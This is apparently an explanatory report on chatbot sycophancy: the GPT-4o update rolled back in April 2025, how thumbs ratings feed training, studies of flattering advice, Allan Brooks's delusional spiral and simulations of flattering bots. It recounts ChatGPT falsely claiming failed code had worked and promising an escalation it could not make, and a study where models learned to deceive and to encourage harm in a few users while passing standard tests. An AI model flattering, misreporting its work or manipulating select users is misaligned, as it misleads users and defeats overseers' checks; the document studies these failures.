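The update did well in offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, yet none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the good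 results, despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that had helped train the update. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained to win their approval will also get good ratings in the test.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the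 update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so people who found ChatGPT unusually impressed with their ideas had little reason to suspect a new model.

The evidence that the ratings caused the problem is limited. In the shorter account, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback", but in the longer one it says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Neither account includes the most direct test, which would be retraining the same update without the thumbs signal.

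### The training loop

Thumbs ratings turn this kind of training into a loop. The developer uses past ratings to predict which replies will earn a thumbs-up, and combines these predictions with other reward signals into a single score. The developer then releases the model trained on that score, and users provide the next set of ratings.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the weight of the ratings. Suppose that when a user says something false, 60% of ratings for agreeing replies are thumbs-up, compared with 55% for correcting replies. In the usual scoring formula, this puts agreeing replies about 0.2 points ahead. Suppose also that a separate accuracy signal puts correcting replies 0.3 points ahead, and that the model agreed with 20% of false claims before this training. If the developer pushes strongly for high scores (β = 10 in the formula from the rice example's section), the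 results are:

| Share of the score based on thumbs ratings | False claims the model agrees with after training |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half | 13% |
| Three quarters | 35% |

The users have the same slight preference in every row. When ratings make up half the score, training still reduces agreement, but by much less than it would with the accuracy signal alone. When they make up three quarters, training increases agreement. If the developer keeps that weighting and starts each update from the previous model, agreement rises to 53% after the second update and 70% after the third.

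Reward models give higher scores to agreement on some questions and to accuracy on others. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on many prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's answer. For each prompt, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

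Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because that person may share the mistake. Thumbs ratings normally come from that person. Mara might well have given the chatbot's advice about rice a thumbs-up because she believed it, even if she didn't like flattery.

### Whether people reward advice that misleads them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. The study tested 11 models on several kinds of question, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

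The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, preprint, October 2025).

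Participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologising. The table shows the difference in average ratings between participants who received support and those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
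| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the supportive chatbot again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI significantly changed how much the advice affected people's judgement of the conflict.

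These results show that people prefer support to condemnation, but the experiments had no neutral or tactfully critical chatbot, which people might have liked as much as the supportive one. Nobody could check who was right in the real conflicts, so some people may have been justified in feeling more certain. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people reward misleading advice, although a forum's moral verdict is less certain than a fact about rice. The findings fit the voting data from Chatbot Arena, where people preferred agreement most strongly when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

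The preprint also shows that GPT-4o was sycophantic before the April update. Cheng and colleagues chose imagined quarrels in which a November 2024 version had sided with the poster. Restoring an earlier version did not end the problem. Allan Brooks's delusional spiral with ChatGPT began afterwards, in May 2025.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

A model can learn to treat users who reward bad advice differently, even if most users reward good advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking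 drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers designed the susceptible users, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. But 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people. A model can also target users more easily than it can target paid raters. A user's messages can reveal what that user wants to hear, while the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply.

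Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

### How a system's bias passes back to people

Using a biased system can also change people's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

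New participants then judged 300 groups, giving their own answer each time before seeing the program's. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 61.4% in the last set of trials. When other participants saw human answers instead of the program's, their bias did not significantly increase.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias. It chose "more sad" every time when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, because the data had no other pattern and always giving the more common answer matched it best.

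Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are probably noisy too, but the comparison with ChatGPT is only approximate. The face program learned to copy people's answers, while GPT-4o learned partly to give answers that people approved of. The researchers also did not retrain the program on the participants' newly biased answers, so they observed only one pass around the feedback loop, not continued growth in the bias.

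In another of their experiments, people estimated how many moving dots were travelling to the right. A biased program increased the bias in their estimates about as much as an accurate program increased their accuracy, but people thought the accurate program had influenced them more. If the same is true of chatbots, users may not notice that a chatbot has changed their judgement, and the developer will not learn of it from users' ratings.

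### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many users openly tried to influence the choice of model by protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life".

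OpenAI quickly reversed its removal of GPT-4o. Willison records that chief executive Sam Altman promised on Reddit to bring the model back for subscribers, and that by 12 August all paying users could select it again. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reports that Altman admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on for work. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* quotes his promise to make GPT-5 warmer, but less "annoying" to most users than GPT-4o.

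The protesters had reasons besides flattery for wanting to keep GPT-4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed about 10% of a larger set of about 57,400 posts as concerning users' rights and the governance of AI.

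The model may still have partly caused these complaints. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised to be emotionally attuned can lead people to oppose its removal. A developer that treats this opposition as ordinary customer feedback may preserve the behaviour that caused it.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 13 February 2026 as the date GPT-4o finally left ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a second user revolt before that date. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred it had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which far more people used.

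### How newer models score

Developers report large reductions in sycophancy after GPT-4o. On an offline test where lower scores are better, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. An online review of company claims, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), confirms that Anthropic reported scores 70% to 85% lower for its Claude 4.5 models than for Claude Opus 4.1.

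Results from an April 2026 test were less favourable. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists sycophancy rates of 16% for Llama 4 Scout, 34% for GPT-4o, 53% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. With 100 items, each rate could be off by about ten points, but the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is probably too large to be due to chance.

The results may conflict because the tests measure different behaviour. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model can flatter people while disagreeing with them. If someone says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the reply would not count as sycophantic on a test of agreement with users' statements.

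These comparisons also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI documented in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cautions that finding no failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Tests for sycophancy could also miss failures, especially if a model flatters only certain users.

### Responsibility for the clicks, and what developers can change

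If OpenAI's explanation of the April update is right, users' ratings contributed to the result, because different ratings would have produced a different model. But removing one person's ratings would have changed almost nothing, so hardly any individual user contributed in this sense. Blame usually also requires some knowledge and control. Users misled by a reply do not know that they are rewarding a mistake, and they cannot control how much their ratings count.

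The #Keep4o protesters knew they were trying to change the product, so they bear more responsibility for what they asked for. A user who rewards harmful replies in order to corrupt a model bears even more. In both cases, the developer still decides what to do with the feedback. OpenAI accepted this about the April update, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

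Developers can change the signal they train models on. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when bad advice has consequences that users notice. It may not help when users never discover the mistake, and the people in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that supported them. Independent raters who can check sources would be less likely to share a user's mistake, but unlike users' clicks, they cost money.

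A developer can also reduce the weight of the ratings. In the made-up example, training increases agreement only if ratings make up more than 60% of the score. Developers can also subtract points from replies that endorse false claims. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. When ratings make up three quarters of the score in the example, that penalty is 0.075 points, which would hold agreement at 20%. This method needs software that recognises such endorsements, and a model might learn to agree in ways the software misses, such as mentioning only the evidence on the user's side.

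The release test may be the easiest of these to fix. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. A sycophancy test should not depend on users' approval. For example, a developer could ask the same questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion in the prompt and count how often the answer changes.

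To find models that mislead only some users, developers would also have to examine conversations like those used in training and check different kinds of user separately. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits before release, but outside auditors usually don't have those conversations. Without them, an auditor could approve a model that gives good advice to 98% of its users and encourages the other 2% to harm themselves.

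## Allan Brooks and other long conversations that ended in delusion

Allan Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto and had no history of mental illness. About a week after OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi because his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about it. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet.

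Brooks gave his entire ChatGPT history to The New York Times, which published its analysis in August 2025 as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. He had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. The conversations took 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, later did his own analysis, which Zeff (2025) describes in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

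The discussion moved from pi to physics, and Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, considers this the point where ChatGPT went from mostly accurate explanation to flattery. It soon called his vague idea about numbers and time "revolutionary".

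Brooks had not finished high school, and he was sceptical. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack standard encryption. When the programs made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. It then urged him to warn the authorities and drafted messages for him to send to security experts and government agencies. Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him that the silence showed how serious his findings were, and that at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

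Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, a chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long argument it said that the discovery was false.

According to Winsome Marketing's account of Adler's analysis, ChatGPT also promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and at first received generic replies about personalisation settings. The false promise could have done further harm, because a user who believes a chatbot has already reported a problem has less reason to report it.

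### Why fifty reality checks failed

Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether its own claims were true, as Steven Schwartz did when he asked it whether one of its invented cases was real. Each answer Brooks got depended on a conversation that already treated the discovery as genuine, so fifty reassurances would be little better evidence than one. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" because they continue a scene much as an actor would.

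The Times tested how other models would have responded to Brooks. Reporters gave excerpts from the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each write the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where they joined the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his supposed breakthrough and encouraged him to eat.

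Changing the model made little difference when the conversation stayed the same, but Gemini answered very differently when given a fresh description of the same idea. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, which suggests that a model needs to read only a short part of such a story before it starts continuing it. The experiment does not show that Claude or Gemini would have led Brooks to the same point from a question about pi, because ChatGPT had helped write the story they continued.

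ChatGPT's memory feature may have contributed. ChatGPT could draw on earlier chats by default, so opening a new chat would not necessarily have given Brooks a fresh opinion. Toner suspects that the feature makes spirals worse. Reports of delusional chats increased around the time OpenAI introduced it, but ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, so the timing is weak evidence.

Brooks reached the free version's usage limit in the first week and paid $20 a month to continue. After that, nothing in the product ended the conversation or told him to sleep. The mathematician Terence Tao, who examined the formulas for the Times, pointed out that long, polished replies with numbered lists look rigorous. The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared in small print below replies insisting that everything was true.

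Brooks contributed the speculative ideas and had no way to judge the mathematics. He was also losing sleep and using more cannabis than usual. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought the cannabis was significant. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without psychological problems, and his therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Some of his friends also came to believe the story, which suggests that it could persuade people who were not ill.

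### What 19 users' transcripts have in common

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many belonged to a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

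The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They then used a version of Gemini to score from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context. For most labels, they counted a score of 7 or more as a match.

In 560 test judgements, Gemini's labels matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly false alarms. In the half of the test that used randomly chosen messages, Gemini found the behaviour being checked for 49 times, while the human majority found it 25 times, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

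Gemini labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In 37.5% of all the chatbots' messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, as Brooks's did, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. When one user shared articles that contradicted the chatbot's claims, the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they had uncovered something others wanted to suppress.

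The chatbots also responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, which the researchers checked by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts.

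After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also continued for longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Affection may have kept people talking, but people who were going to talk for hours anyway may also have been more likely to become attached.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic interest or claim to be sentient, but they did not test whether this would prevent delusional spirals.

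### Technological folie à deux

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user expresses a mistaken belief, and the chatbot validates it in a confident and sympathetic tone. The user becomes surer of the belief and more attached to the chatbot, then returns with a stronger version of the belief, which shapes the next reply.

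This is a conversation loop, and it needs no further training because chatbots already adapt to what a user has written. As the attachment grows, the user may also spend less time with people who would disagree. The researchers support the theory with simulated conversations and with what two of them have seen in their own clinics. (Three of the authors work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind.)

They think the loop could affect anyone but expect some people to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so lose chances to test their beliefs against other people's.

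*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison to folie à deux is more figurative than accurate. In the classic cases, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them who does not have psychosis, but a chatbot has no mental illness to pass on. The latest diagnostic manuals have also dropped folie à deux as a separate diagnosis.

The comparison may still be useful for treatment. According to the University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, shared delusions often end only when the second person gets away from the first. Brooks stopped believing his delusion after he consulted a system that had not been part of the conversation. People who tell nobody about their conversations are less likely to hear an outside view.

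### The case against blaming chatbots

Delusions have incorporated new technology for at least a century. In 1919, Viktor Tausk described patients' delusions of an "influencing machine", sometimes connected to their beds by invisible wires. Radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Chatbots might be doing the same for people who would have become ill anyway. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the reported cases involved people with existing mental health conditions. Long conversations could also be a symptom, since people in a manic episode often sleep little and talk a lot.

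Unlike a radio, a chatbot responds to what the person believes. It could strengthen an existing delusion, as Sarai may have done for Chail. But the published cases are poor evidence of how often this happens. All 19 of Moore's participants had logs that showed signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people whose long conversations ended well, so it cannot show whether flattery is more common in delusional spirals than in other long conversations.

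In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether the chatbots merely echoed their users. They built a statistical model that uses who endorsed a delusion earlier, and how long ago, to predict whether the next message will endorse one. If the chatbots only echoed, their messages should not help predict what users wrote next. The model fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbots' influence on users.

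The model also estimates how strong each kind of influence was and how quickly it faded. The last column shows the researchers' averages converted into odds.

| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Turns until half the influence is gone | Average effect on the odds of another delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
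| User's messages on the same user | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot's messages on the same chatbot | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot at first, but the effect soon faded, so its average over the conversation was small. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect. If this is right, a chatbot that stopped flattering users could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with what it had already written. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether models can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

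These results concern prediction and don't establish cause, because something else could have influenced both parties' messages. For example, a conversation that stays on one strange subject would produce runs of similar messages from both sides. The software that labelled each message also had access to the three messages before it, which may have exaggerated the links. An experiment would give a clearer answer, but the researchers considered it unethical to induce long delusional episodes.

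### How common these conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations each week (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was a small fraction of 1%. The estimate does not show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, because some users will be experiencing psychosis or mania in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot.

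Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to search about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases in which the chatbot encouraged false beliefs. No people read the conversations. The paper found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them (about 1 in 1,300), meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information. In 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100), it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of that belief.

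The researchers also examined conversations with at least moderate potential for distorting beliefs. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. The typical user sought confirmation, received it and built on it, and the distortion grew over time in most of these conversations. This matches the pattern that Dohnány and colleagues describe, and the researchers' sample is much broader than Moore's.

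OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations, so their figures are not comparable. If 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, Anthropic's rate of 0.076% gives about 15 severe conversations, which could involve 15 people or one. Anthropic also examined each conversation separately, so it could have missed a belief that grew over several weeks of short chats. It could also have missed a user who acted on a belief without telling Claude.

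In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting their beliefs, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, probably because many of them already regretted it.

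These ratings could therefore feed a training loop, but they don't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts. Picking the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

Clinical evidence is still limited. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Case notes can include people who would never join a support group, but they miss anyone who did not see a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist did not record chatbot use.

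### Whether newer models handle long conversations better

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of psychosis or mania, or was exploring a pseudoscientific idea. For half the conversations, research assistants copied messages by hand into the ChatGPT website. The rest used the API, which lets programmers send messages to a model directly.

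On the website, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions or escalating the drama was three times as common with GPT-4o as with GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of the conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as it went on. GPT-5's timing is probably better for someone whose beliefs are becoming more extreme.

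Tests through the API misrepresented how the models behaved on the website. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. Results also changed quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour through the API. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same.

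Twenty turns is also very short compared with Brooks's more than 5,000 exchanges, and the researchers used temporary chats, which excluded any effect of memory. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra, so these results are weak evidence of how current models behave after weeks of conversation.

### Safeguards for long conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that the company says reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reports that on prompts related to psychosis, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92%, and that OpenAI put reliability in long conversations above 95%. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than OpenAI reported.

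OpenAI built some of these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Choosing such cases can also exaggerate progress, because a new model can improve on the old one's known failures while making new mistakes elsewhere. Adler has warned, in a post quoted by Santa Clara University, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that "reflect[s] positively upon the company".

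A safeguard that checks one message at a time may miss a spiral, because each reply can look only slightly too encouraging. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that users in its internal tests showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, so they do not seem to make ordinary chats worse. But the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they might not have helped Brooks, who was trying to protect people from a danger that did not exist.

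Extending such detection to delusions would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is in a spiral, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. About 11 of every 12 people it flagged would not be in a spiral. Some would be novelists or role-players, and a few might be mathematicians with a good idea. These false alarms are a reason to start with a mild response, such as suggesting a break, and to have a person review the conversation before doing anything more intrusive.

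Vasan recommends that companies interrupt very long conversations and remind users to sleep. In August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks. A break might help with exhaustion, but the user can return to the story the next morning if the chatbot has retained it.

Brooks's experience with Gemini suggests another safeguard. A developer could have a second model assess the user's central claim without seeing the conversation, then show the user its answer. The second model would need a neutral description of the claim, because a summary written by the first model could repeat its flattery. Researchers could test this by replaying real transcripts such as Brooks's and inserting the second opinion at different points.

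Replaying transcripts would show whether the chatbot changes course, but not whether the user would. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Brooks had doubts from the first night and sought a second opinion, but someone already certain may dismiss a second opinion or ask the chatbot to explain why that opinion is wrong.

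## Two studies of how agreement misleads a careful user

Allan Brooks doubted his discovery from the first night and still came to believe in it, so carelessness alone does not explain his delusion. Two studies from February 2026 examined whether an agreeable chatbot could mislead even a user who reasons well. Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideally rational user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) made a similar argument mathematically, then ran an experiment with 557 people.

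### How the simulated conversation works

The simulated user wants to settle a question that has two possible answers. Suppose the question is whether a herbal remedy works, and in fact it doesn't. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the simulation and describes it with these symbols:

- H is the answer. H = 1 is the true answer (the remedy doesn't work) and H = 0 is the false one.
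- p(H = 0) is the user's confidence in the false answer, which starts at 50%.
- H* is the opinion the user voices in a given round.
- D₁ and D₂ are two facts that only the bot sees, such as how two patients fared. Each favours the true answer with probability 0.6 and the false answer with probability 0.4.
- ρ is the fact the bot reports.
- π is the sycophancy rate, the chance that the bot flatters the user in any given round.

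In each round, the user first voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to belief, so someone who is 70% sure the remedy works says so 70% of the time. The bot then looks at the two facts. If it is flattering the user in that round, it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.

Finally, the user updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an answer by how much more likely the evidence would be if that answer were true than if it were false. A trusting user assumes the bot always picks its fact at random. A fact favouring the false answer would turn up 60% of the time if that answer were true and 40% of the time if it weren't. Hearing one therefore multiplies the odds of the false answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A fact favouring the true answer divides them by 1.5.

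If the user hears 12 more facts for the false answer than for the true one, the odds in favor of the false answer rise from even to about 130 to 1, or 99.2% confidence. The simulation counts a conversation as a delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer.

A bot that can lie will confirm the false answer every time the user states it. A bot limited to true facts can do this only when at least one of its two facts favours that answer. Both facts favour the truth in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds, so the bot can confirm the false answer in the other 64%. An impartial bot would report a fact favouring the false answer 40% of the time.

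### Results for trusting and suspicious users

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a suspicious user, who knows the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then uses each reply to revise both the estimate of π and the belief about the remedy. The table shows how often spirals occurred.

| | Bot that can lie | Bot limited to true facts |
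|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | About half of conversations when the bot always flatters | Less often, but above the impartial level even at π = 0.1 |
| Suspicious user | At most about 1.5%, and above the impartial level only for π from 0.1 to 0.5 | At most about 1.5%, and above the impartial level from π = 0.2 upwards |

Konigsberg's 50-round version gave similar results for the trusting user and the lying bot, with spirals in 44.5% of conversations at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. A bot that always flatters causes spirals in no more than about half of conversations because the user starts undecided. The user's first few opinions are as likely to be right as wrong, and the bot strengthens whichever answer the user begins to favor.

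In the simulation, a truthful bot that always flatters misleads people through its choice of facts. When the user is undecided, it reports facts for the false answer 40% of the time, as often as an impartial bot does. But the more often the user voices the false answer, the more often the bot looks for facts to support it. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, over half of the reported facts favour it, and the conversation tends to make the user more confident. In a conversation with no time limit, about 15% of trusting users would reach 99% confidence in the false answer. With an impartial bot, fewer than 1% would reach that level, through bad luck.

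Random errors do less harm than flattery because they don't depend on what the user has said. If a bot invents every fact by tossing a coin, a user who is 90% sure of the false answer hears support for it half the time, compared with 90% of the time from a bot that lies to flatter the user. Over 50 rounds, about 9% of trusting users would reach 99% confidence in the false answer with the coin-tossing bot, compared with about half with the flattering one. Chandra and colleagues found that random errors were generally less harmful to suspicious users too. The exception was when the bot made things up in at least 80% of rounds, because constant flattery is easier to recognise than constant random error.

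This is also why moderate flattery was the most dangerous when a suspicious user faced a lying bot. If the bot agrees with everything, the user soon notices and stops learning from it. But when it flatters only some of the time, the user correctly concludes that it is often informative, and so gives some weight to its flattering replies too. Flattery is also harder to detect when it uses true facts, so suspicious users did slightly worse with the truthful flatterer than with the lying one.

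Suspicion therefore greatly reduces the risk in the simulation but does not remove it. Its drawback is that a user who has recognised a constant flatterer learns almost nothing and stays near 50%. To study the effect on other people, Konigsberg extended the simulation so that the user talks to a friend for ten rounds after leaving the chatbot. At π = 0.8, the friend's average confidence in the true answer was 9.8 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial bot. When the user was suspicious, it was still 9.4 points lower.

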